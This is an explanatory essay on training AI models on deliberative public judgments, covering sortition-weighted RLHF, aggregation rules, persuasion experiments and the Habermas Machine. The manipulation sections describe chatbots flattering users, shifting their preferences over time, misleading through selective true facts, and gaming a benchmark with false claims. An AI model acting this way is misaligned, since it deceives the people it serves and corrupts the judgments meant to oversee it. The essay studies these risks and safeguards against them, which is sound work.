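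The scores for 65 answers correlated strongly with experts' own ratings of how well the answers served the objectives (r = 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match). That is encouraging for the last step, though the sample is small and Konya and colleagues didn't train a model on the scores. The experts had more opportunity to deliberate than the public, so the method as tested combines quick public agreement on aims with considered expert judgment on means.

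### Comparisons from a panel chosen by lot

A developer can also skip the rules and train on the panel members' own choices. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) did this in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* without convening a panel. They used PRISM, an existing dataset in which people talked to several chatbots and scored the answers. PRISM also records details such as raters' age, religion and education, which public preference datasets rarely do.

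A lottery selected a panel of 145 from 1,394 raters. The panel had to match the US adult population on seven characteristics, to within 10% of each target share. The lottery made the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, so that nobody was left out merely for belonging to a scarce group.

Sana and colleagues trained models in two ways. In the *hard panel*, only the 145 members' choices count, and each member counts equally however many answers they compared. In the *soft panel*, everyone's choices count, but each rater's weight is the probability that the lottery would have picked them. For example, if a pool has eight graduates and two non-graduates, and a panel of four needs two of each, every graduate has a weight of 0.25 and every non-graduate has a weight of 1. Each group's weights add up to 2, so the two groups have equal influence. They prove that soft weighting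 gives the same training objective as averaging over all the panels the lottery might draw.

They compared these with a model trained on the full dataset and one trained on PRISM's own representative US sample of 230 people. To test the models, they took the 75 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, had GPT-5.2 write 40 questions for each, and had it rank the models' answers by how well they fitted the principle. The order was the same for Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters:

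| Training data | Raters | Pairs of answers | Approximate passes through the data | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 1 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 3 |
| Full dataset | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 4 |

With the largest model, the hard panel's answer beat the full dataset's answer 62% of the time, and the soft panel's answer beat it 52% of the time. The untrained model came last.

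Some of these results are hard to explain by the idea that representative raters make a model more faithful to the public. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, yet the panel did better than PRISM's US sample at matching principles that Americans had chosen. The hard and soft panels have the same objective on average, so the large gap between them must have another cause, perhaps chance, since only one panel was drawn.

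It could also come from repetition. Every model received the same number of training updates, so those with less data saw each pair more often (the table's figures for passes are calculated from the published settings). The ranking follows the number of passes except for the last two models, which are close. Sana and colleagues checked for this by training the two leading models for fewer steps, so that they changed about as much as the others. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank only a little, so repetition is a less likely explanation, though the smaller datasets also differ from the larger ones in ways other than representativeness. The clearest evidence for weighting is the soft panel's small advantage over the full dataset, since both used the same pairs.

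The panel was roughly representative, but its members did not deliberate. They had scored the answers during their conversations, before anyone put them on a panel. Choosing raters by lot changes whose approval a model learns from, but that approval is still immediate.

Combining this route with deliberation would take little extra time. If 500 panel members spent one more hour comparing answers, at two minutes per comparison, they would produce 15,000 comparisons, well over twice as many as the hard panel's model learned from. But their judgments would be well considered only on topics they had discussed. A weekend spent discussing privacy, for example, would do little to improve their judgment of an answer about a lease.

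### The panel's split as the target

The third route keeps a panel's disagreement instead of looking for a winner. In the earlier example, 45% of the public called the nurse's plan irresponsible after a weekend of discussion. A developer could put the question to the model, let *p* be the probability that it answers yes, and adjust the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

> −[0.45 × ln(p) + 0.55 × ln(1 − p)]

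The minimum is at *p* = 0.45, so the model learns to answer yes 45% of the time, as the panel did. With the same panel result, standard RLHF with β = 0.1 would have trained the model to answer yes 12% of the time.

None of the projects described above trained a model this way, although deliberative polls produce suitable data. With 500 people chosen at random, the panel's figure would have a margin of error of about four points either way, so a developer who trains a model to say yes 45% of the time would be claiming more precision than the panel can give.

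The kind of question the panel voted on matters more. In the Meta forum, people gave opinions about how chatbots should behave, and those don't translate easily into probabilities. After deliberation, 54% of Spanish participants wanted chatbots to be humanlike and 33% did not. A chatbot that seemed human in 54% of its conversations and robotic in the rest would please almost nobody. Opinion shares suit questions that users might ask a chatbot, such as whether a plan is irresponsible. For design questions, the developer has to pick a default, let users choose, or find a compromise that the survey didn't offer.

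Percentages also leave out the conditions people attach to their views, which a written principle could include. Many of the 45% might drop their objection if the family kept a year's income in reserve, and an adviser would want to know that.

### Errors in extending a few judgments to many cases

Both principles and learned predictors let a panel's judgments reach cases it never saw, and each step can introduce mistakes. Suppose an AI judge, following the panel's principles, picks the answer the panel would have picked 90% of the time. A reward model trained on the judge's choices then agrees with the judge 85% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the reward model agrees with the panel in

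> 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

or 78% of cases. The second term covers the cases where two mistakes cancel out.

An overall figure like this can hide systematic errors, which are worse than random ones because tuning exaggerates them. For example, a judge that regularly mistakes a warm tone for respect could agree with the panel on nine requests in ten and still teach the model to flatter people on the tenth.

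The two methods tend to fail differently. A principle states what matters, so it can apply to a new topic, but an AI has to interpret it. People who all voted for "respectful" answers may disagree about whether correcting the nurse is respectful. Training a reward model on comparisons doesn't require anyone to put a standard into words, but the model must infer which features of the chosen answers mattered, and it may end up rewarding length or jargon. It is also likely to be least reliable on topics far from those in the panel's comparisons.

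A developer can measure some of this before the panel disbands. Ten members could each judge the same 200 pairs of answers to real requests, and the developer could compare their majority choices with the AI judge's. At two minutes per pair, this would take about 67 person-hours, or 1% of the panel's time. If the judge matched the majority on 80% of the pairs, the true rate of agreement would probably lie between 74% and 86%. Reading the mismatches would also show whether they had anything in common.

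*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) suggests having AI agents deliberate on people's behalf, a more radical answer to the shortage of human time. This could cover far more questions. But an agent that argues on the nurse's behalf has to predict how she would respond to each argument, so its conclusions would need checking against real people's in much the same way.

### The comparison that would test deliberation directly

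None of the projects described here trained matched models on the same people's judgments from before and after deliberation. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in who had written the principles. Sana and colleagues varied whose choices counted. The Meta forum recorded the same people's opinions before and after discussion, but those opinions were about proposals rather than answers, and no model was trained on them. We therefore know that deliberation can change what people say they want from a chatbot, but these studies don't show whether the change would persist through conversion and training, or whether users would notice it.

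The experiment wouldn't be especially difficult. Panel members would compare the same pairs of answers before and after a weekend of discussion, and researchers would train one model on each set of comparisons with identical settings. A control group would make the comparisons twice without deliberating. The test questions should include topics the panel never discussed. If the two models differed only on the topics the panel had discussed, a developer would need a new panel for each subject, and the time required, at 6,000 hours for 20 proposals, would be a serious obstacle.

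## Which target is easier to manipulate

A model trained on human judgments can earn more reward by giving better answers or by changing how people judge its answers, whether they judge after ten seconds or after a weekend of discussion. The model only has to make a good first impression to win immediate approval, but to win a considered judgment it has to influence what the judgment is based on: which facts the person has seen, whom she has listened to, and what she has come to want since she first asked.

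If answers that shift people's standards score well, tuning makes such answers more common, even if nobody intends it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), RLHF may already reward models for manipulating users. Training can reinforce only influence that happens before the rating. A rater who judges a single answer on the spot can be influenced by it for only a few seconds, but when a user gives a rating after two months of daily conversation, training can reinforce anything the model did in that time that raised the rating.

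### When changing someone pays better than serving them

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem formally. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every step with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the score depend on θ (theta), the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the same step may get one score from the person before the change and another from the person after it. A developer then has to choose whose scores to add up. The researchers compare eight options, including these three:

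> real-time reward = each step, scored by the person as they are when that step begins
>
> final reward = every step, scored by the person as they are at the end
>
> initial reward = every step, scored by the person as they were at the start

Suppose the nurse talks to a chatbot about her café in two consecutive months. Each month the chatbot can either weigh the risks with her or urge her on with flattery and hand-picked stories of owners who got rich. A month of urging persuades her, and from then on she finds talk of risk tiresome. The table gives invented scores for one month.

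| What the chatbot does | Score from the nurse as she is now | Score from the nurse once won over |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the risks | 6 | 2 |
| Urges her on | 3 | 10 |

Over two months, the totals are:

| What the chatbot does in both months | Real-time reward | Final reward | Initial reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the risks | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Urges her on | 3 + 10 = 13 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

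Changing the nurse's preferences earns more than serving them, by one point under real-time reward and eight under final reward. Over a single month, weighing the risks would earn more than urging her on under real-time reward, by 6 to 3, but urging her on would still earn more under final reward, by 10 to 6.

Final reward is appealing because people's judgments often improve with time, and it is the closest of the three to a considered judgment. But Carroll and colleagues describe it as "carte blanche" for influence, because it gives no weight to the earlier person's objections. They put ordinary RLHF in the same group. A rater judges an answer after reading it, when any flattery or omission has already affected them. Immediate approval can therefore be manipulated too, though it leaves much less room for influence before the verdict.

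Waiting can also expose manipulation. In another of their examples, clickbait gets a recommender system more attention at first but later erodes its users' trust, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it and one that plans further ahead won't. If the nurse sees her bank balance before she gives her final score, urging her on may no longer raise that score. The benefit of waiting therefore depends on whether she experiences the harm before she gives the score and still recognises it as harm.

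Initial reward removes the direct incentive to change the user's mind, but it holds her to whatever she thought at the start. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a client, Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

Their most cautious option allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI at all. Suppose that silence would earn 5 points a month from either version of the nurse. Weighing the risks earns less than that from the nurse who has already been urged on, and urging her on earns less than that from the nurse as she is now. No mixture of the two satisfies both versions, so the chatbot would have to say nothing.

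The numbers also can't show which changes are manipulation. If the nurse had been too timid and the chatbot had helped her gain confidence through honest encouragement, the tables could look the same. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples, where telling a different story about the same mathematics can make the influence seem welcome.

### Whether later endorsement is enough

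One response is to let an AI influence people as long as they endorse the result. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, include this among several limits on how an AI may change a person. Their condition of *reflective endorsement* is

> D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ (tau) is everything that happened up to a final time T, θ_T is the person's preferences at that time, and D is how dissatisfied they are when they look back. D is high if they can see a readily available alternative they would have preferred. The developer sets ε, the amount of dissatisfaction to tolerate.

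This doesn't escape the problem, because the judge is again the person at the end. In the nurse's case, let D be the number of points by which the best alternative would have beaten what happened. If the chatbot weighs the risks in both months, she ends up as she began, and if it urges her on in both months, she ends up won over. Either way she wouldn't change anything, so D is 0. If the chatbot weighed the risks in the first month and won her over in the second, she would give what happened 2 + 10 = 12 points and the best alternative 20, so D would be 8. The condition therefore penalizes a chatbot more for starting to manipulate her late than for manipulating her from the start.

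Kanwal and Tran add other conditions to endorsement. *Bounded influence* limits how much a person's preferences can differ, in total and at any one step, from what they would probably have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention by the AI. *Epistemic integrity* requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not be expected to grow. Together, these conditions could stop the chatbot from winning the nurse over with misleading stories, which reflective endorsement can't do.

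But a cap on influence would also stop a chatbot from helping a timid nurse become more confident, unless the developer chose a baseline that allowed it. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for an AI tutor. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone is already on a harmful path, as with addiction. Someone has to decide which changes are acceptable before the cap can limit the others. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the system would have to infer them from what the nurse says and does, which it also influences.

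### How far chatbots can move people

These incentives matter largely because chatbots can change people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 76,977 people in the UK in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. For part of the study, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, rather than whether the person would like it. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one.

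With openly available Llama models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With leading commercial models, it added only about 0.6 points. The most persuasive models and instructions generally produced the largest number of checkable claims. Telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making many claims than a cause of persuasion.

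*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments in which chatbots shifted opinions on policy by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The chatbots made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, so more information is a poor defence if the persuader supplies it.

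Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. A developer who waited that long before asking for a judgment would therefore avoid most of the effect of a single conversation.

A chatbot's influence on people's values may not fade with time. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short discussions made people's moral evaluations either more lenient or more stringent, and that the effect grew over at least two weeks. This finding and the previous one don't conflict, because they concern different kinds of judgment and different lengths of time. But a developer can't assume that waiting two weeks will undo a chatbot's influence.

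Many people also return to chatbots too often for any influence to fade. Surveys cited in *Tailored to you* (2026) found that about a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults use AI daily. In the paper's own experiment, people felt closer to a chatbot and told it more about themselves over successive sessions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' preferences towards its own ends and then appears to serve those preferences. This happens to the nurse in the second month, although experiments so far have shown only parts of the process.

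Measuring what people do instead of what they say wouldn't solve the problem of manipulation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that chatbots had sizeable effects on petition signing and donations. They were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to a children's charity.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct comparison of a first impression with a better-informed view. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a chatbot that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, the chatbot raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1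 when it argued against it. Results were similar in the second experiment, which used the ordinary GPT-4o.

In both experiments, people thought the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy had better arguments, gave them more new information and was more collaborative. A reward model trained on those ratings would favour the misleading chatbot. The researchers then told people that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. This was an unusually favourable test, because the correction came immediately and people knew they had been deceived. Even so, it suggests that raters who hear an independent reply can recover from a deception they would otherwise have rewarded.

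Misleading people with true statements is harder to stop. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its attempts to promote conspiracy theories still raised belief in them by 4.6 points on average. In some conversations it ended up arguing against the theory, but in others it picked out suggestive facts and left out the context. A chatbot could mislead the nurse in the same way with five true stories about cafés that made money.

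### Comparing a chatbot's influence with a deliberative poll's

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose in *DeliberationBench* that developers judge whether a model's influence is healthy by comparing it with the effect of deliberative polls. They would be somewhat reassured if talking to a chatbot changed people's opinions in much the same way as a weekend of balanced briefing and argument. People would not have to agree on which opinion is right, only that deliberation is a fair way to reach one.

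The experiment used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, including America in One Room and the US part of Meta's 2023 forum. It randomly assigned each of 4,088 people in the US to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average. The rest, a control group, talked to it about travel. Everyone gave their opinions on the proposals before and after the conversation.

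Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support among people who discussed them with a chatbot. The association was statistically significant both for US policy (p = 0.02) and for questions about chatbots (p = 0.01), but not in the control group (p = 0.46 and 0.26). Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the topic caused the association. This is plausible, but the control group was only a third as large, so a weak association would have been harder to detect there. A significant result in one group but not the other also doesn't by itself show that the groups differ.

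The standard deviation of opinion fell by 0.13 on the ten-point scale when people deliberated in the polls, but after the chatbot conversations it rose by 0.11 for US policy and 0.10 for chatbots. The rise was significant on its own but not when compared with the control group (p = 0.07), so it is safer to conclude that talking to a chatbot didn't bring people together than that it drove them apart. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed with the chatbots.

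A shift in average opinion can look like the result of deliberation even if the chatbot is only agreeing with everyone. Suppose a deliberative poll moved average support for a proposal from 5 to 5.5. A chatbot could match that by moving one user from 7 to 9 and another from 3 to 2, encouraging each in the view they already held. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason for the lack of convergence, but they haven't tested it.

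People in the same study rated the six models quite differently. They found DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities. Yet the models changed people's opinions in very similar ways. If that holds more generally, users' immediate approval is weak evidence of how a model changes their views.

Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to train models to do well on the benchmark. One proposal, a government bond for every newborn, lost much of its support in Dallas. A model rewarded for reproducing that fall could do so by falsely claiming that the bonds would bankrupt the health service. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt concede that a model might already be moving people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They don't regard a perfect correlation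 as ideal either, because another sample of citizens might have changed their minds differently. They would use the benchmark to detect problems, treating a correlation of zero or below as cause for concern.

### The two targets, threat by threat

On this evidence, considered judgment is harder to manipulate than immediate approval when the manipulation is in the answer itself, but easier when someone can manipulate the conditions in which people reflect. The table assumes that immediate approval means a quick rating of one answer.

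| Threat | Target that resists it better | Reason or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Considered judgment, if raters hear another side | People often rate agreeable answers highly on the spot. A delay alone is a weak remedy, because some users stay satisfied with false beliefs even after acting on them. |
| False claims | Considered judgment, if someone independent checks the claims | People rarely notice inaccuracy unaided, but in the experiments by Costello and colleagues a correction more than reversed the effect. |
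| Selective framing | Probably considered judgment | An opponent can supply what the model left out. A fact-checker may find nothing to correct. |
| Control of the briefing | Immediate approval | A quick rating doesn't depend on a briefing, whereas a slanted one can push a whole panel the same way. |
| Slow change of values | Immediate approval, if the considered judges have used the model for a long time | The model gains more from changing people when they judge everything at the end, as in the nurse's two months. |
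| Organised pressure | Considered judgment, if organisers choose the panel by lot and collect answers privately | Campaigners can flood an open feedback button, but they can't volunteer for the panel. |

In experiments in New Haven and Tanzania, balanced briefing material had little effect on opinions until people also met and talked. Someone who controlled only the briefing booklet might therefore influence opinions less than someone who also chose the experts. But a booklet written to persuade could be more effective than the balanced material used in those experiments.

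Immediate approval has only a limited advantage over considered judgment when a model changes users' values slowly. Rating a single answer doesn't reward the model for influencing a user over a long period, but if the same users keep rating new versions, their ratings will reflect whatever earlier versions did to their values. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodically retraining a reward model may not help, since a person whose preferences have already changed will express the new ones again. A panel of people who have barely used the model would be better protected from this influence than a daily user, whether that user rates each answer immediately or judges the model at the end of the year.

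The verdict on organised pressure rests on reasoning rather than experiments. If raters are otherwise evenly split between two answers and a campaign supplies one rating in ten, all for the same answer, the split becomes 55% to 45%. By the arithmetic used earlier, with β at 0.1, the tuned model then gives the favoured answer 88% of the time. Anyone who can open enough accounts can attempt this. To sway a panel of 500, campaigners would have to reach people whose names they may not know, and with private answers they could not check whether a bribe had worked.

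If manipulators did reach the panel's members, though, they would need to sway only 25 of the 500 to produce the same 55%. A panel that meets for months gives them time to try, and if they managed to fill it with like-minded people, it could polarise without further help. The developer could also apply pressure, since it usually writes the raters' instructions and may pay for the panel.

### Protecting the deliberation

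The simplest safeguard is to give raters information the model didn't help produce. Simulated hindsight works for the same reason, since the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by persuading the simulator. The nurse, for example, would read the lease itself instead of the chatbot's summary.

This is harder to arrange for a panel. Some members will probably use a chatbot every day, and may ask it about the day's discussion that evening. The people who write the briefing may use one too. Organisers can ask members not to, or ask afterwards whether they did, but they can't supervise 500 people at home. A briefing written by people may still not be neutral. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts still have to choose what goes into it.

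Opposing experts help with selective framing because each has a reason to mention what the other omitted. They can't help if both make the same mistake, or if neither knows an important fact. A human expert may also be outmatched by a chatbot presenting the other side. In the contest with the debaters, the chatbots made at least eight checkable claims for every one their opponents made, and the audience couldn't easily tell which were true. Limits on speed and length would remove much of that advantage, judging by the same experiments. Organisers could also give the human expert time to check the chatbot's claims beforehand.

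It also makes sense to keep the model being trained out of the deliberation, including drafting the briefing, moderating the groups and summarising what they said. If it did any of these and were then rewarded based on the panel's verdict, training could favour briefings that lead people to prefer its answers. Using another company's model may provide less independence than it seems to, because the six models in DeliberationBench influenced people in similar ways.

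The separation can't be complete, because the panel has to read the model's answers to judge them, and a persuasive answer can start to undo a weekend of balanced discussion. Before seeing any answers, members could write down what a good one should contain and judge the answers against that list. However, a rigid checklist might make them mark down an answer that contained something better.

The remaining safeguard is to audit how the finished model affects people's opinions. Kroner Dale and colleagues suggest publishing DeliberationBench results in model cards, the documents that developers release with new models. To save money, they plan to test each release on simulated users first and run an experiment with people only if something looks unusual. Simulated users can be poor stand-ins for real people, so the first test would be only as reliable as the simulation. The polls also go out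 of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed within a few years.

A shift in opinion doesn't by itself show that anything went wrong. Kroner Dale and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for leaving users' views alone might stop people from changing their minds when they want to. An audit therefore needs to examine how the model persuades as well as how much. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a method, tested on Gemini 3 Pro, that measures how often a model uses manipulative cues in realistic conversations and how those conversations affect people's attitudes and behaviour.

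Sharma and colleagues would go further and train with reward models that explicitly favour answers that leave users in control of their own beliefs and decisions. That would address the incentive directly, but a model can also learn to exploit a score for empowerment, for example by ending all one-sided advice with a reminder that the choice is the user's.

Slow changes are the hardest to detect in an audit. In the follow-up of the contest between AI and human persuaders, 2,782 people rated their opinions again, and the remaining effect was 1.9 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5. With 300 people, the margin would have been more than four points, too wide to distinguish the effect from chance. An audit of that size could pass a model that shifts its users' opinions by two points a year in the same direction, and those users would be among the people rating the next version.

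## Disagreement that remains after deliberation, and who decides

A panel can hear balanced evidence, resist outside pressure and still disagree after deliberating. A developer who wants to train on its judgments then has to decide how to combine them, and the rule they choose can erase minority views even if everyone has thought carefully. People often confuse this choice with the choice of which judgments to collect, for example when they blame quick ratings for the loss of minority views.

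### One hundred raters, before and after

Suppose 100 raters consider whether the nurse's plan is irresponsible. They see two answers, A (yes) and B (no). On first reading, 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B. After a weekend of briefing and discussion, 45 prefer A, 35 prefer B, and 20 prefer C, an answer that nobody had offered them: "Yes, unless the family keeps a year's income in reserve."

Reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so second choices matter too. Suppose everyone who favours A or B ranks C second, as a compromise, and the 20 who favour C split evenly between A and B for second place. Then C beats A by 55 to 45 and B by 65 to 35, even though the fewest people rank it first. The table shows the results of four ways of combining the judgments. The tuning figures use the earlier formulas, with β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives each available answer equally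 often.

| Way of combining | First reactions | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices wins | A | A |
| Standard reward model and tuning | A 98%, B 2% | C 93%, A 6%, B under 1% |
| Distributional | A 60%, B 40% | A 45%, B 35%, C 20% |
| Overton | A and B | A, B and C |

The weekend has no effect if the developer counts only first choices. Counting the later choices instead cuts A's share from 98% to 6% under standard tuning, so the model almost never gives A, even though 35 raters still favour it after hearing the other side.

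All the figures for C assume that somebody adds it to the list. If the raters only judge the original pair again, the 20 have to choose between A and B even though neither option expresses their view, and the model's behaviour depends on how they choose. If they split evenly, A wins by 55 to 45 and the tuned model gives it 88% of the time. If all 20 pick B, because they would accept the plan with a reserve, the model gives A only 12% of the time.

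Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show formally how a forced choice can record a preference a person doesn't have, either because their priorities conflict or because neither option matters to them. In simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

Raters often use such an option when they have it. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in Montréal that tuned an image generator on residents' preferences about public spaces. In a later workshop, 25 residents made 2,100 comparisons between the tuned and the original model. They preferred the tuned model's image in 33% of comparisons and the original's in 14%, and chose "neutral" in 52%. Excluding the neutral answers would have given the tuned model a 70% win rate. Neutral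 answers were more common when the images looked alike, the request was vague, or the question depended on something a picture can't show.

### Keeping the minority in

An Overton answer needs to include all the reasonable views, though not their exact percentages, and AI models are not yet reliable at collecting those views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising people's opinions on ten public questions and found that the models systematically under-represented minority views. In the example, a summary that dropped C would lose the only answer about what the nurse could change in her plan.

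A distributional model needs a training method that doesn't push it towards a single winning answer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward models and giving each a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one answer equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 60% of raters prefer A at first and 40% prefer B, the set could be one reward model that prefers A, weighted 0.6, and another that prefers B, weighted 0.4. The developer then tunes a separate language model on each reward model. The system can show users answers from all the language models, let them pick a model, or draw one at random according to the weights.

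Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward models can closely match raters' disagreements. To keep the average squared error below ε, the number of models needs to grow only in proportion to 1/ε. In their experiments, these sets matched the disagreements better than the best possible single reward model of the usual winner-takes-all kind.

But matching every pair doesn't guarantee that the set represents the raters. Here is a different group of 100 people:

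- 35 rank the answers A, B, C
- 10 rank them A, C, B
- 10 rank them C, A, B
- 45 rank them C, B, A

Their head-to-head results are the same as those of the raters after deliberation: A beats B by 55 to 45, C beats A by 55 to 45, and C beats B by 65 to 35. Yet nobody in this group puts B first. A set of reward models could therefore be perfectly calibrated and still produce a system that never gives B, the favourite of 35 real raters. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that one can't recover the mix of preferences from comparisons alone if the data doesn't record who made them. A developer could avoid the problem by asking each rater to rank all three answers.

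### Whether deliberation removes disagreement

Deliberation seems to clarify disagreement more often than it removes it. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) examined rankings from nine deliberative polls on 13 issues. It measured agreement by summing the squared share of people who ranked each option first, so that unanimity scores 1. On this measure, the 100 raters would fall from 0.52 (0.6² + 0.4²) to 0.37. Agreement in the real polls also fell slightly, by 0.046 on average, and rose on only 4 of the 13 issues.

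Yet people's rankings came closer to being single-peaked. The share of people whose rankings fitted a common line, such as the line from cautious to bold, rose by 10.1 percentage points on average. List and colleagues use energy policy to illustrate how this could happen. Participants learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. They can then disagree about how much to pay for clean air while agreeing that gas lies in the middle.

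The 100 raters end up in this position, with A at the cautious end, B at the bold end and C between them. When preferences are fully single-peaked, the option favoured by the person in the middle of the line beats every other option head to head. C is that option here, which is why it wins under a standard reward model. It is a reasonable compromise, though 80 of the 100 raters would have preferred a different option.

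The improvement was largest on little-discussed issues (0.141) and absent on three that the public already knew well, including whether Australia should become a republic (−0.006). On those three issues, people who did better on factual questions after the event moved towards a common line, and those who did worse moved away from it. Nine of the 13 issues came from polls by Texas electricity companies, so the averages may not apply to moral questions like the nurse's. According to a summary by PoliSciData, theoretical work by Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy in 2021 also found that deliberation among strongly opinionated people can make a group's preferences less coherent.

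Discussion can also change what people think they are judging. In another part of the Montréal project, 12 residents in three groups scored photographs of streets for qualities such as accessibility and inclusivity, first alone and then, after discussion, by agreeing on scores as a group. Mushkani reports that the group scores were not just averages of the individual ones, and that in several cases people had reinterpreted a criterion or noticed something new in the picture. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but a developer can't assume that averaging ratings people gave alone will recover their judgment as a group.

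The groups also recorded their reasons and whatever they still disagreed about. Mushkani wants cities to keep a register of such disputes and limit how they use an AI system where a dispute remains. A chatbot's developer could similarly train the model to give one answer where the panel agreed and several where it didn't.

### A machine for finding common ground

The best-known attempt to use AI to help people agree is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes its process for groups of about five people. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings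 as votes and shows the group the leading statements. Members rank these and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticism to revise it. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

Group members preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine does better than professional mediators.

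People also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points, equivalent to four people in a hundred changing sides. It did not rise in separate groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. The machine's revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than their share of the group (0.36, against an average share of 29%). Even so, opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

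Much of the agreement may have come from wording. Participants said their view hadn't changed in 60% of rounds, but in 67% they said the group's final statement expressed their current view better than their own original did. Both must have been true in at least a quarter of rounds. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement can be useful, but a model trained to win everyone's endorsement might learn to be vague. All 100 raters could endorse "parents should weigh such risks carefully", even though it wouldn't help the nurse.

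The same team repeated the study with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Agreement rose again, and opinions shifted in a common direction on five of nine questions, though not on Brexit. Participants in this virtual assembly received no briefing and heard from no experts, so the study tested mediation without much of what makes a judgment considered.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that Volpe objects to making consensus the goal of deliberation, on the grounds that Habermas himself did not think it should be. MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a letter in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have trusted the statements because an AI seemed objective, without understanding the choices its designers had made.

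One of those choices is the rule for counting votes. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can change this rule to give minorities more influence. An earlier version of the machine could maximise either average approval or the approval of the most dissatisfied member. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes a veto-based guarantee under which, roughly speaking, 35% of a group can rule out the 35% of possible statements they like least. With such a rule, the 35 raters who favour B could block a statement that condemned the nurse outright.

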